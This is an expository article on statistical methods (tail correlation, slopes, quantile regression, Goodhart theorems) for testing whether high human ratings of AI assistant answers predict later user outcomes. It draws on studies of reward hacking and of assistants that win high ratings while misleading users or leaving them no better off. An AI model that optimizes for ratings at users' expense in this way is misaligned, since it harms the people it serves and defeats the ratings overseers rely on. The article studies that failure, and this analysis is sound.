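# Statistical tools for detecting tail dependence between human ratings and later outcomes

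## Ratings, later outcomes and what a single correlation leaves out

Developers of AI assistants collect people's ratings of answers and use them to choose between answers and to train later versions. People rate an answer right away, but much of its benefit or harm appears only later. Statisticians have several tools for testing whether ratings and later outcomes still agree among the highest-rated answers. This matters because selection and training favour those answers.

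A *rating* is a person's judgement of a response or a conversation, made before its consequences are known. An *outcome* is a later measure of whether the person benefited, such as task success, regret or well-being. A high rating can be followed by a poor outcome. For example, someone who asks an assistant which television to buy might give its clear, confident reply five out of five, then find a month later that the set lacks the resolution she had asked for. Someone else might like a plan for better sleep when he first reads it, but find some weeks later that it has changed nothing.

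In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the shopping case with 200 participants. Each participant had a requirement to meet, questioned a chatbot about products whose features were hidden, and decided whether to buy. People who used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave it an average rating of 3.74 out of 5. After they learned whether the purchase met their requirement, the average fell to 2.65. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to keep or return the item, was 0.64. A second chatbot, trained on feedback that took simulated consequences into account, was rated 3.69 before the result was revealed and 3.71 after, with a regret rate of 0.23. The two chatbots were therefore nearly equal on immediate ratings alone. Because the purchases were simulated and participants learned the result within the same session, the study shows how much ratings can change once people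 know the result, but it provides much less evidence about how they change after a month of ownership.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) asked 2,302 UK residents to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed health, careers or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Participants rated the conversation immediately and answered further questions two to three weeks later. By then, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) similarly reports that assistants that sought a relationship with the user lifted immediate mood by about 2.5 percentage points more than assistants that avoided one, but produced no lasting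 gain in psychosocial health.

These studies all compare group averages, so they don't show whether conversations with the highest ratings had better outcomes than those with merely good ratings. A developer needs to know this before selecting on ratings.

### Correlation, tails and optimization strength

A *correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that summarizes how closely two measures follow a straight line. It equals their covariance (the average product of the two measures' deviations from their means) divided by both standard deviations. A *percentile* is the value below which a given percentage of cases fall, so 90% of ratings lie below the 90th percentile. The tenth of cases above that point form the *top decile*. The *tail* of a distribution is the set of extreme values at either end. It has no fixed border, and analysts may start the upper tail at the top decile or much higher.

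The *outcome-by-rating curve* shows the average outcome at each level of the rating. *Tail divergence* means that this curve stops rising, or falls, among the highest ratings although the overall correlation is positive. This definition excludes cases without a positive overall correlation, which an ordinary correlation is enough to detect. For example, Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback between ratings and true utility, a score for whether the purchase met the requirement and at what price.

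Ratings from everyday use give some reason to look for tail dependence. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, classified over 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's assistant Claude had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions got thumbs up more often than average. The rate was far below average where the transcript showed that users had already acted on the assistant's words against their own values, often with regret, but above average where users had come to hold false beliefs, presumably because they had not noticed. These ratings have only two values, however, so if more than a tenth are positive, an analyst cannot use them to identify a top decile.

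*Optimization strength* is how hard developers select or train a system for high ratings. They can increase it by keeping a smaller top-rated share of responses, by training longer against a model that predicts ratings, or by *best-of-n*, which means drawing n responses and keeping the one with the highest rating or predicted rating. Sharma and colleagues treat a larger n as stronger optimization. As n grows, selection quickly concentrates at the top of the scale. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that at n = 64, about half of the selected responses score above the 99th percentile.

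A correlation measured before selection describes only the responses that existed then. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) builds on this to define "reward hacking" as optimizing a proxy that correlates with the true goal under ordinary behaviour, when doing so breaks the correlation and leads to worse results on the true goal than before. In the paper's traffic simulation, higher average vehicle speed went with shorter commutes as long as the cars drove much as people do. When the software controlling some of the cars learned to maximize average speed, total commuting time increased.

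### Two datasets with the same correlation

Two invented datasets show how much a single correlation can leave out. Each contains 10,000 rated conversations. The ratings, R, follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), so the 90th percentile is R = 1.28. The outcomes have mean 0 and variance 1.

In dataset A, ratings and outcomes are jointly normal, so their scatter plot forms a single elliptical cloud. The average outcome at rating R is 0.5R, so it rises by half a point for each extra rating point, both in the middle of the scale and at the top.

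In dataset B the average outcome rises with slope 0.6 up to the 90th percentile and falls with slope −0.4 above it:

average outcome in B = 0.05 + 0.6R − max(R − 1.28, 0)

The last term is zero below the bend and reduces the slope by 1 above it. The constant 0.05 keeps the mean outcome at zero. Outcomes scatter around the curve with a variance of about 0.72, which brings the total variance to 1.

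Since both variables have variance 1, the correlation equals the covariance. In A this is 0.5. In B the term 0.6R contributes 0.6, and the scatter contributes nothing, because it does not depend on R. From the 0.6 one has to subtract the covariance between R and max(R − t, 0), where t = 1.28. R has mean zero, so this covariance is simply the average of their product. With φ for the standard normal density,

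∫ₜ^∞ r(r − t)φ(r) dr = ∫ₜ^∞ φ(r) dr = P(R > t) = 0.1

The first equality follows from integration by parts, because rφ(r) is the derivative of −φ(r). The correlation in B is therefore 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, the same as in A.

More generally, when ratings are normally distributed, their covariance with the outcome equals the average slope of the outcome-by-rating curve over all cases. In B, the slope is 0.6 for nine tenths of the cases and −0.4 for the other tenth, so the average is 0.54 − 0.04 = 0.5. A reversal that starts at a higher rating affects the average even less. A slope of 0.51 below the 99th percentile and −0.49 above it also gives a correlation of 0.5.

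Embrechts, McNeil and Straumann (1999), in *Correlation and Dependence in Risk Management*, call linear correlation a natural measure of dependence for normal and other "elliptical" distributions, whose contours of equal density are ellipses. They trace common fallacies about correlation to the assumption that its properties under these distributions also hold under others. The correlation of 0.5 determines the whole relation between rating and outcome in dataset A, but only an average slope in dataset B.

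Suppose now that a developer keeps only the highest-rated conversations and averages their outcomes. The expected values are these:

| Conversations kept | Average rating | Average outcome in A | Average outcome in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Top 50% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Top 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1.33 | 0.26 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.37 | 1.68 | −0.02 |

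In A, stricter selection by rating always raises the average outcome. In B, mild selection works slightly better than in A because the slope below the bend is steeper. The average in B peaks at about 0.66, when roughly the top 15% of conversations are kept. Stricter selection than that lowers the average further and further, until the top one in a thousand do no better than conversations picked at random.

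B's shape is plausible. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) describes one way a similar reversal can arise on problems whose answers are either right or wrong. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, wrong answers eventually make up most of the highest scores, so best-of-n first improves and then degrades as n grows. However, Gui and colleagues examined real pools of candidate answers, scored by models that predict ratings, and found that such failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. Their outcome was whether an answer was correct, which is easier to establish than whether a person was better off a month later.

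### Standard error, statistical power and reliability

The table gives the averages that unlimited data would produce. A sample of 10,000 conversations gives estimates, and the *standard error* is the typical distance between such an estimate and the true value. For an average, it equals the standard deviation of the cases divided by the square root of their number. The overall correlation uses all 10,000 conversations, so its standard error is below 0.01, but the top 0.1% contains only ten, so their average outcome has a standard error of about 0.27.

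*Statistical power* is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. It can be low in dataset B, where the average outcome falls from 0.67 between the 80th and 90th percentiles of ratings to 0.63 in the top decile. Even with 1,000 conversations in each group, that drop of about 0.05 has a standard error of about 0.04, and a conventional test at the 5% level would detect it in fewer than one sample in four. The absence of a rise like dataset A's is much easier to detect, because A's average climbs from 0.52 to 0.88 between the same two groups. An analyst with B's data could therefore reject A's straight line with confidence and still be unable to show from this comparison that outcomes fall. Comparing narrower bands further up would make the drop larger but leave fewer conversations in each band.

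Researchers usually choose a study's statistical power before they collect data. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) planned a five-day study of personalised advice and set 0.30 standard deviations as the smallest difference of interest. They ran 5,000 simulations and aimed for at least 90% power with 380 people per condition. That sample size suits a comparison of whole groups, but the top decile of each group contains only 38 people.

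*Reliability* is the share of a measure's variance that is not measurement error. If a fifth of the variance in ratings came from haste, passing mood or slips of the finger, their reliability would be 0.8. Measurement error, missing data and a poor choice of analysis can each produce *spurious divergence*, an apparent tail divergence that isn't real, or hide a real one.

### Four questions about the highest ratings

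The *correlation within the top decile* most directly measures whether a higher rating still goes with a better outcome among the best-rated conversations. It is positive in dataset A and negative in dataset B. Even in A it is well below 0.5, because a correlation shrinks when it is computed over a narrow band of ratings (range restriction). A low value therefore does not by itself show tail divergence.

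*Quantile regression* models a chosen percentile of the outcome, such as the 10th, as a function of the rating, so it can detect harm that the average hides. Suppose 100 people give some medical advice the highest rating, and 85 of them benefit while 15 are harmed. The average outcome can still look excellent. If the 10th percentile falls as ratings rise while the average keeps rising, selecting for high ratings helps most users but harms a minority.

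A *tail-dependence coefficient* measures whether extremes occur together. An analyst calculates what proportion of the conversations in the top 10% of ratings are also in the top 10% of outcomes, then repeats this for the top 1%, the top 0.1% and so on. The coefficient is the limit of that proportion as the threshold rises. To look for harm, the analyst pairs the highest ratings with the lowest outcomes. The coefficient uses only ranks, so it depends on the *copula*, the joint distribution of the two variables after each has been replaced by its rank. Whether raters used a 5-point or a 100-point scale doesn't matter, provided the scale is fine enough to separate the top cases.

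An *outcome curve plotted against optimization strength* most directly helps a developer decide how strongly to select for high ratings. The table for datasets A and B is a coarse version of such a curve. An analyst can compute the curve from existing data if selection only picks among responses that already have ratings and outcomes. But training can also lead an assistant to produce kinds of response that aren't in the data, and someone has to measure the outcomes of those separately.

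## Theory: what decides the result of selecting the highest-rated responses

A response can get a very high rating because it is very good or because the rater overrated it by a lot. The result of strict selection depends on which of these is more common among the highest ratings. To study this, theorists write each rating as a true value plus an error:

R = V + X

Here R is the rating, V is the true value (what a perfectly measured outcome would record) and X is the error, R − V. The equation holds by definition, so all the assumptions are about how X behaves.

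Selecting the responses with ratings R above a threshold t gives an average true value of E[V | R > t]. This section examines how that average changes as t rises. In the examples below, V has mean 0, so an average of 0 means that the selected responses are no better on average than responses chosen at random.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

An error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−cx) with c > 0. Otherwise it is *light-tailed*. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Student's t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped, but it is heavy-tailed because the chance of exceeding a large x falls only as 1/x³. An error from this t distribution exceeds five standard deviations about once in 600 draws, compared with about once in 3.5 million for a normal error.

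The total error in a rating will be roughly normal if it comes from many small influences, such as the answer's length or the rater's mood. A heavier tail could come from careless raters, or from rare answers that persuade people of something badly wrong.

An error on a five-point scale cannot exceed four points, so strictly speaking it cannot be heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls an error effectively heavy-tailed if it takes large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

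### Selection when the error is independent of the true value

Kwa and colleagues prove two theorems about selection above a threshold. Both assume that the error is statistically independent of the true value.

In Theorem 5 the error is heavy-tailed, and E[V | R > t] returns to the overall average of V as t rises. The theorem has three conditions:

- V has a finite mean.
- The error is "subexponential", which is slightly stricter than heavy-tailed. When the sum of two such errors is very large, one of them almost always accounts for nearly all of it.
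- Very high true values are much rarer than equally large errors. Formally, tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Selection fails because a very high threshold hardly distinguishes between ordinary responses, and the third condition makes exceptionally good ones too rare to make a difference. A response with true value v passes the threshold t with probability P(X > t − v). If P(X > x) falls as 1/x³, a response with true value 2 is (10/8)³, or about twice, as likely to pass a threshold of 10 as one with true value 0. At a threshold of 100, it is only 1.06 times as likely to pass.

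Theorem 6 covers errors with very light tails, where P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t rises. Normal errors meet this condition. If V also has a finite mean and no upper limit, E[V | R > t] grows without limit as t rises. For any level c, the proof compares responses worth less than c with responses worth more than c + 1. The worse responses need at least one extra point of error to pass. As t rises, that extra point becomes ever less likely, so the worse responses' share of those selected shrinks to zero, however common they were at the start. Since this holds for every c, the average true value of the selected responses eventually exceeds any level. With a normal error of standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 10, a response with true value 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as one with true value 0.

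Neither theorem covers some types of error. Gui and colleagues analyze the case where the true value has an upper limit, for example when the outcome is whether a task succeeded. The true value of the selected response then approaches that limit if the errors are normal, and falls back to the average if they are heavy-tailed. If the errors have exponential tails, it levels off somewhere between the two.

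Two cases with the same overall correlation show how late the difference can appear. Let V be standard normal and let the independent error have variance 3, so that the correlation between rating and true value is 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5. In one case the error is normal, as in dataset A. In the other it has the t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, whose variance is exactly 3. When V is standard normal, integration by parts gives

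E[V | R > t] = f(t) / P(R > t)

where f is the density of the ratings. With normal errors, the ratings above a high threshold lie ever closer to it, so the ratio grows. With the heavy-tailed errors they spread out, and the ratio falls towards zero.

| Responses kept | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, t error |
|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Top 10% | 0.88 | 0.92 |
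| Top 1% | 1.33 | 0.64 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.68 | 0.29 |

Selection under the heavy-tailed error works slightly better at first. The result peaks at about 0.93, when roughly the top 7% remain, and then declines. The average of the top decile alone would not show this decline.

Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated best-of-n with n up to 65,536. With normal errors, the true value of the selected response kept rising. In five of the six combinations with heavy-tailed errors from t or lognormal distributions, the true value rose and then began to fall at an n of roughly 100 to 1,000.

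Developers also train assistants to get high ratings, often with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the assistant's distribution of responses has moved from the original one. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the ratings are heavy-tailed, an assistant can reach an arbitrarily high average rating with almost no divergence by producing extremely overrated responses slightly more often. Its average true value can stay close to where it began. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-n avoids the severe form of this failure if the ratings' tails fall at least as fast as e^(−x^θ) for some positive θ. The average rating then grows no faster than a power of log n, but the true value is not guaranteed to rise.

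### When selecting the top 1% needs a correlation of 0.99995

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine the correlation between the measure and the true goal within the top share α of cases. They call Goodhart's law "weak" when further selection becomes useless and "strong" when it becomes harmful. They conclude that when errors are independent, safely selecting the top 1% can require an overall correlation of 0.99995.

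Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of the true value. If the error is independent of the true value, the correlation between rating and true value is ρ = 1/√(1 + ε²), so ε = √(1/ρ² − 1). El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that in one setting the harm begins when the share of responses kept falls to about ε. A correlation of 0.99 gives ε = 0.14, so the harm begins when a developer keeps only about the top 14%. Keeping only the top 1% without harm requires ε to be about 0.01, which corresponds to ρ = 0.99995.

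In that setting, the true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the error follows a power law (its density falls as a power of its size), and ε is small. Since no true value exceeds 1, the highest ratings require large errors. A response with a lower true value needs a larger error to pass the threshold, and under a power law, the larger the error needed, the more the actual error exceeds that minimum on average. So among the responses that pass, those with lower true values tend to have higher ratings, and the correlation becomes negative.

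The rule α ≈ ε also leaves out constant factors. With these included, the average true value in the same setting peaks when the share kept is ε/√12 (about 0.29ε), for every power law with finite variance. For the peak to fall at the top 1%, the correlation must be 0.9994, still far above what anyone could expect of human ratings.

The result depends heavily on the assumed distributions, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang's other cases show. If both the true value and the error are normal, the correlation among the top cases falls towards zero extremely slowly. If the true values follow a power law too, harm may start only under much stricter selection, at about the top one in four million in their example with ε = 1/256. If the true values have a sufficiently heavier tail than the errors, the correlation at the top approaches 1.

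The rule only holds for small errors. For a correlation of 0.5, it would give a meaningless share of 173%. The heavy-tailed case in the table above has that correlation, and selection still helps down to the top 7%. The figure of 0.99995 is therefore good evidence that a high correlation does not guarantee safe selection, but ratings don't have to reach it.

### Errors that depend on the true value

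Independence is a strong assumption. Raters may find it easy to recognize an excellent answer and hard to judge a mediocre one, or they may make their largest errors on persuasive but wrong answers. The online essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* advises that with an independent, light-tailed error "you can go full speed ahead". Kwa and colleagues show by counterexample that this can fail without independence.

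In the counterexample, the true value V is standard normal. The rating error is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2 for responses with V between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. Raters are therefore right on average at every true value, and exactly right about the best and worst responses. The correlation between rating and true value is 0.52. If the error had a standard deviation of 2 for every response, the correlation would be lower, at 0.45, but selection could raise the true value without limit.

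In the counterexample, nearly all the responses selected at a high threshold t are middling. An excellent response passes only if its true value exceeds t, and the probability of that falls roughly as e^(−t²/2). A middling response needs an error of about t, and the probability of that falls more slowly, roughly as e^(−t²/8).

Direct calculation shows that the average true value of the selected responses approaches 1 as t rises. Kwa and colleagues state that it returns to 0, the overall average. Among the middling responses, those with V near 1 need a slightly smaller error than the rest to be selected, and with normal errors this advantage keeps growing as t rises. The selected responses therefore concentrate at the upper edge of the middling range. Kwa and colleagues' main point still holds, because the average does not grow without limit.

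The limit is also a poor guide to realistic samples. The average true value is 0.74 when the top 37% of responses remain, 0.47 for the top 10% and 0.34 for the top 1%. It then recovers so slowly that an analyst with an ordinary dataset would see only the decline. When fewer than one response in two million remains, the average is still only 0.57.

Extreme selection returns exactly the average true value only if the spread of the error peaks there. Gui and colleagues prove a general version for true values within a limited range and normal errors whose standard deviation varies continuously with the true value. Extreme selection then leads to the true value with the largest error spread. For example, if the true value V is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the error's standard deviation is 2 − |V|, selection ends at 0. The spread matters more than the true value at high thresholds t because,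 in the exponent of the normal density, it affects a term that grows with t², while the true value affects one that grows only with t.

If the spread of ratings is largest for bad responses, selecting the highest-rated response can do worse than picking at random. Gui and colleagues simulated this at six levels of correlation and found a clear decline in four. In one of those four, the score still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, meaning it put roughly 83% of pairs in the right order. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* describes the case where each response is either right or wrong, so the highest score among the right responses competes with the highest score among the wrong ones.

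Checking the spread of the error isn't enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an example in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, but its tail gets heavier as the true value gets worse. The average true value of the selected responses then falls without limit.

Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true value matters more in practice than heavy tails. They scored 16,000 texts from a chatbot with a model that predicts ratings, and the scores looked approximately normal. Yet earlier experiments had found that true performance fell when developers optimized hard against such models. Dependence would explain both findings.

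### The curve at high ratings

These results also show why a developer can't judge the result of selection from the correlation among the highest ratings alone. With normal, independent errors, that correlation falls to zero while the average true value keeps rising. In other cases, the average levels off below its maximum or falls to its minimum. If independence isn't assumed, any of these can happen, and a developer needs to know which.

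The quantity to estimate is therefore the outcome-by-rating curve at high ratings. E[V | R > t] is the average of this curve over all ratings above t. Raising t slightly increases that average if the curve at t lies below it, and decreases it if the curve lies above. The curve includes the combined effect of heavy tails and dependence, so an analyst need not separate true value from error. A tail-dependence coefficient, by contrast, does not determine the average outcome. Gui and colleagues show that the result of best-of-n also depends on the scores only through this curve, once scores are converted to ranks. If the curve never falls, increasing n does not lower the expected outcome.

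Data can show the curve only up to the highest ratings in the sample. The theorems also make assumptions about whether the error's tail is heavy, whether true value has an upper limit, and whether error and true value stay independent at the extremes. These assumptions concern what lies beyond the sampled range, so no finite sample can settle them. A sample of 10,000, for example, has a 37% chance of containing no case from the top 0.01% of the underlying distribution.

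How much this matters depends on how many responses developers plan to select from. Gui and colleagues prove that if two curves differ only in the top fraction δ of scores, their best-of-n results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range of true values. For δ = 0.01%, this bound is 0.6% of the range at n = 64 but 63% at n = 10,000. In one of their simulations, the errors came from a t distribution with 30 degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed, so the true value of the selected response must eventually return to the average as n grows. It was still rising at n = 512, the largest value they tried. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve to values of n larger than the pool of responses measured.

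## Correlation within the top tenth of ratings

The simplest way to examine the highest ratings is to compute the correlation between ratings and outcomes within the top decile of ratings. The covariance and both standard deviations must come from that decile alone, so that each rating counts as high or low relative to the other top ratings.

In dataset A this gives 0.23 instead of the overall 0.5, although the average outcome rises as steeply at the top as anywhere else.

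### Why the correlation falls when nothing is wrong

The square of a correlation is the share of the outcome's variance associated with differences in rating. In dataset A, the average outcome at rating R is 0.5R and the ratings have variance 1, so differences in rating contribute 0.5² × 1 = 0.25 to the outcome's variance. The scatter around the line contributes the other 0.75. The share is therefore 25%, and the correlation is its square root, 0.5.

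In the top decile, every rating exceeds 1.28 and most lie just above it. Their variance is only 0.169, so they contribute 0.25 × 0.169 = 0.042 to the variance in outcomes. The scatter is still 0.75, because conversations with the same rating differ in outcome as much as before. Ratings therefore account for 0.042 / 0.792, or 5.3%, of the variance in outcomes within the top decile, and the correlation is the square root of that share, 0.23.

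This is range restriction. Boyer, Gibson and Loretan (1997), in *Pitfalls in Tests for Changes in Correlations*, prove the general formula for jointly normal data. For an overall correlation r,

r_top = r / √(r² + (1 − r²) × Var(R) / Var(R in the top group))

For dataset A this is 0.5 / √(0.25 + 0.75 / 0.169) = 0.23. The formula can shrink a correlation towards zero but cannot change its sign.

The formula does not describe dataset B, because the relationship between ratings and average outcomes bends. Within the top decile, however, the average outcome follows a straight line with slope −0.4. The correlation there is the slope times the standard deviation of the ratings, divided by the standard deviation of the outcomes: −0.4 × 0.411 / 0.866 = −0.19. The table gives the same calculation for other groups, along with the slope of the best-fitting straight line.

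| Conversations kept | Variance of ratings | Correlation in A | Correlation in B | Slope in A | Slope in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top 50% | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Top 20% | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.09 | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Top 10% | 0.17 | 0.23 | −0.19 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| Top 1% | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | 0.50 | −0.40 |

B's −0.19 should therefore be compared with 0.23, the value a straight line would have produced, not with 0.5. Range restriction also weakens negative correlations, so B's correlation is closer to zero in the top 1% than in the top 10%, even though outcomes fall just as steeply in both groups.

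The figure of 0.169 applies only to normally distributed ratings. Boyer and colleagues' proof needs normality only to split the outcome into a linear function of the rating and a remainder independent of the rating. Where that split holds, the formula works for ratings of any distribution, provided the analyst uses the variances from the data. If ratings are spread evenly along a 100-point scale, for example, the top tenth has one hundredth of the total variance, and an overall correlation of 0.5 shrinks to 0.06. On a five-point scale, the top tenth may consist entirely of fives, in which case its ratings have no variance and the correlation is undefined.

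### The same mistake in finance

Boyer and colleagues show that splitting data into calm and turbulent days produces different correlations between two assets even when the relation between them never changes. Many analysts had split their data this way, found different correlations, and concluded that correlations "break down" in a crisis. This worried risk managers because a bank often protects itself against a loss on one asset by holding another that moves with it, which works only if the correlation between the two is stable.

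They tested this on the daily changes in the German and Japanese currencies against the dollar from 1991 to 1998, about 2,000 days. The overall correlation was 0.504, almost the same as in dataset A. They then sorted the days into tenths by the change in the German currency. The correlation was 0.285 in the top tenth and 0.322 in the bottom tenth, and ranged from −0.03 to 0.20 in the eight tenths between them. They simulated jointly normal data with a constant correlation to get a 90% interval for each tenth. The observed correlation fell within the interval in nine of the ten groups, the number expected on average.

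The pattern is U-shaped because the outer tenths cover a wider range of values than the middle ones. For the same reason, comparing the correlation in the top tenth of ratings with that in the tenth just below it is also misleading. In dataset A, the correlation is 0.07 for ratings between the 80th and 90th percentiles and 0.23 for those above the 90th, so ratings seem to become more informative at the top even though the relation is the same.

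Selecting part of the data can also raise a correlation. If an analyst keeps only the top 5% and bottom 5% and analyzes them together, a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.77. A developer who followed up only the best-rated and worst-rated conversations would therefore overestimate how well ratings predict outcomes. *Evaluating Correlation Breakdowns during Periods of Market Volatility* (Loretan and English, 2000) extends the argument to turbulent markets such as those of autumn 1998, when correlations may have risen only because prices varied more.

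Boyer and colleagues argue that a difference in correlation between subgroups is not evidence of change until the analyst has worked out what difference the split itself would cause. This does not prove that correlations are constant, and they note that other evidence suggests correlations change over time.

### Why a slope is safer

Range restriction by rating does not affect the slope of the regression line if the average outcome is a linear function of the rating. If that function has slope b, the covariance between rating and outcome within the selected group is b times the variance of the group's ratings. The regression slope is the covariance divided by this variance, so it equals b. In dataset A, the slope is therefore 0.5 in every row of the table, and an analyst can directly compare the slope in the top decile with the slope in the rest of the data.

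The same problem occurs in medical research. *Correlation in restricted ranges of data* (Bland and Altman, 2011) discusses a study of 150 diabetic patients in which waist size and body mass index had a correlation of 0.85. The investigators found weak or no correlation among patients with a body mass index between 25 and 35, and concluded that measuring the waist was particularly important in these patients. Bland and Altman took a different sample with a correlation of 0.82, divided it into four bands of body mass index, and found a lower correlation in every band. They note that the regression line would be the same within each band, apart from random variation.

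A second advantage of the slope is that it doesn't depend on the scatter of the outcomes. Suppose the scatter in A's top decile were 1.5 instead of the 0.75 found elsewhere, perhaps because highly rated advice is also more ambitious. The correlation there would drop from 0.23 to 0.17, but the slope would still be 0.5, and selecting for higher ratings would raise the average outcome as much as before. The correlation depends on the slope, the spread of the ratings and the scatter of the outcomes, but only the slope describes the outcome-by-rating curve.

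Within the top decile, the usual tests for a linear relation between ratings and outcomes give exactly the same p-value whether they use the slope or the correlation, so the slope is no more sensitive. Random error in the ratings also distorts the slope by flattening it.

### Selecting on the outcome as well

Selecting by rating does not change the slope because it keeps every outcome at each selected rating, so the average outcome at that rating stays the same. If selection also depends on the outcome, these averages change, and neither the formula nor the slope is reliable.

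Suppose an analyst takes the whole top decile of dataset A and adds conversations from the next decile down only if their outcome was above 1. A company could end up with such a sample by following up all its best-rated conversations, plus slightly lower-rated ones whose users later wrote to say that things had gone well. The added conversations have lower ratings but a higher average outcome, 1.54 compared with 0.88 in the top decile. They make up less than a quarter of the combined sample. The correlation in that sample is −0.04 and the slope is −0.07, although the true slope is 0.5 throughout.

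If the analyst had instead added only conversations that turned out badly, the ratings would have looked more informative than they are. The direction of the bias therefore depends on which outcomes are missing at which ratings. The analyst can't learn this from the selected sample and has to know how the cases were selected.

### How many top-rated conversations a test needs

Statisticians usually plan such tests with Fisher's transformation, z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)). For n pairs of ratings and outcomes, the standard error of z is about 1/√(n − 3), whatever the true correlation. To tell a correlation r₁ from r₂ with 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, a study needs about

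n = 3 + (2.80 / (z₁ − z₂))²

The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the 5% significance level, and 0.84, for 80% power. For a test that distinguishes a correlation of 0.23 from zero, z₁ is 0.235 and z₂ is 0, so n is 145. Only one conversation in ten is in the top decile, so the study needs 1,450 conversations in all, unless it samples top-rated conversations at a higher rate.

| Top-decile correlation | Compared with | Top-decile pairs | Conversations in all |
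|---|---|---|---|
| −0.19 (dataset B) | 0.23 | 46 | 460 |
| 0.23 (dataset A) | 0 | 145 | 1,450 |
| −0.19 (dataset B) | 0 | 215 | 2,150 |
| 0.12 (A with half the slope at the top) | 0.23 | 580 | 5,800 |

The first row shows that a reversal as sharp as B's is fairly easy to distinguish from a steady rise. Showing that outcomes actually fall requires ruling out zero, which takes more than four times as many conversations. Detecting that a curve has gone flat at the top also takes the 145 pairs in the second row. A curve that only becomes less steep is much harder to detect.

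Fisher's formula is an approximation here because top-decile ratings are not normally distributed, but it closely matches Boyer and colleagues' simulations. With 2,000 days, about 200 of them in the top tenth, 90% of the simulated correlations fell between 0.117 and 0.342, and the formula gives 0.12 to 0.34. The table also treats the expected correlation of 0.23 as known, although the analyst has to estimate it from the overall correlation. With 460 conversations, this adds an uncertainty of about 0.02, which is small compared with the top-decile correlation's standard error of about 0.15. Ratings that are not bell-shaped can change the required number of pairs far more. If ratings are evenly spread, the expected correlation is 0.06, and distinguishing it from zero takes about 2,360 top-decile pairs.

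Boyer and colleagues advise analysts to begin with a model that allows for a change in the relation, estimate it, and only then test for the change. Applied to ratings, the model could be the one that generated dataset B:

average outcome = a + bR + c × max(R − t, 0)

Here t is the 90th percentile and c is the change in slope above it, which is 0 in dataset A and −1 in B. Because the model uses every conversation, a total of about 210 is enough to detect B's bend with 80% power, and about 1,100 is enough to show that the slope above it is negative. These smaller samples are enough only if the two lines meet and the analyst fixed t before looking at the outcomes. Someone who tries many positions for the bend and reports the most striking one will also find bends in dataset A, which has none.

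### The dispute over research grants

Data on research funding in the United States include ratings and later outcomes on a larger scale than any published study of AI assistants. Committees of scientists judge applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which converts the judgements into percentile scores, where 0 is best, and funds applications mostly in that order. The scores serve as ratings, and publications and citations as outcomes. Several teams have analyzed these data and reached seemingly contradictory conclusions.

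In a paper reprinted as Science in the Classroom's *Does peer review choose the best science?*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied 137,215 grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. All were R01s, the NIH's main type of grant, which funds individual research projects. Li and Agha used a regression model for counts, in which each extra point of score changes expected citations by a fixed percentage. They compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation (about 10 points) worse was associated with 14.8% fewer citations and 7.3% fewer publications.

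They also fitted a smooth curve instead of a single slope, and it was steepest among the best scores, which is the opposite of tail divergence. Grants scored near 0 produced about 0.05 more articles in the most cited 0.1% than grants scored near 10, enough to double the average number of such articles per grant.

Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because applications with worse scores now seldom get funding. Each one-point worsening in score was still associated with 9.6 fewer citations, but r² was 0.0078, a correlation of about 0.09. Ranking by score put a grant with above-median citations ahead of one with below-median citations 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score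 of 0, 17% produced no citations. Fang and colleagues concluded that reviewers cannot pick out the most productive of the good applications, and suggested that the NIH might identify the top 20% and choose among them by lottery.

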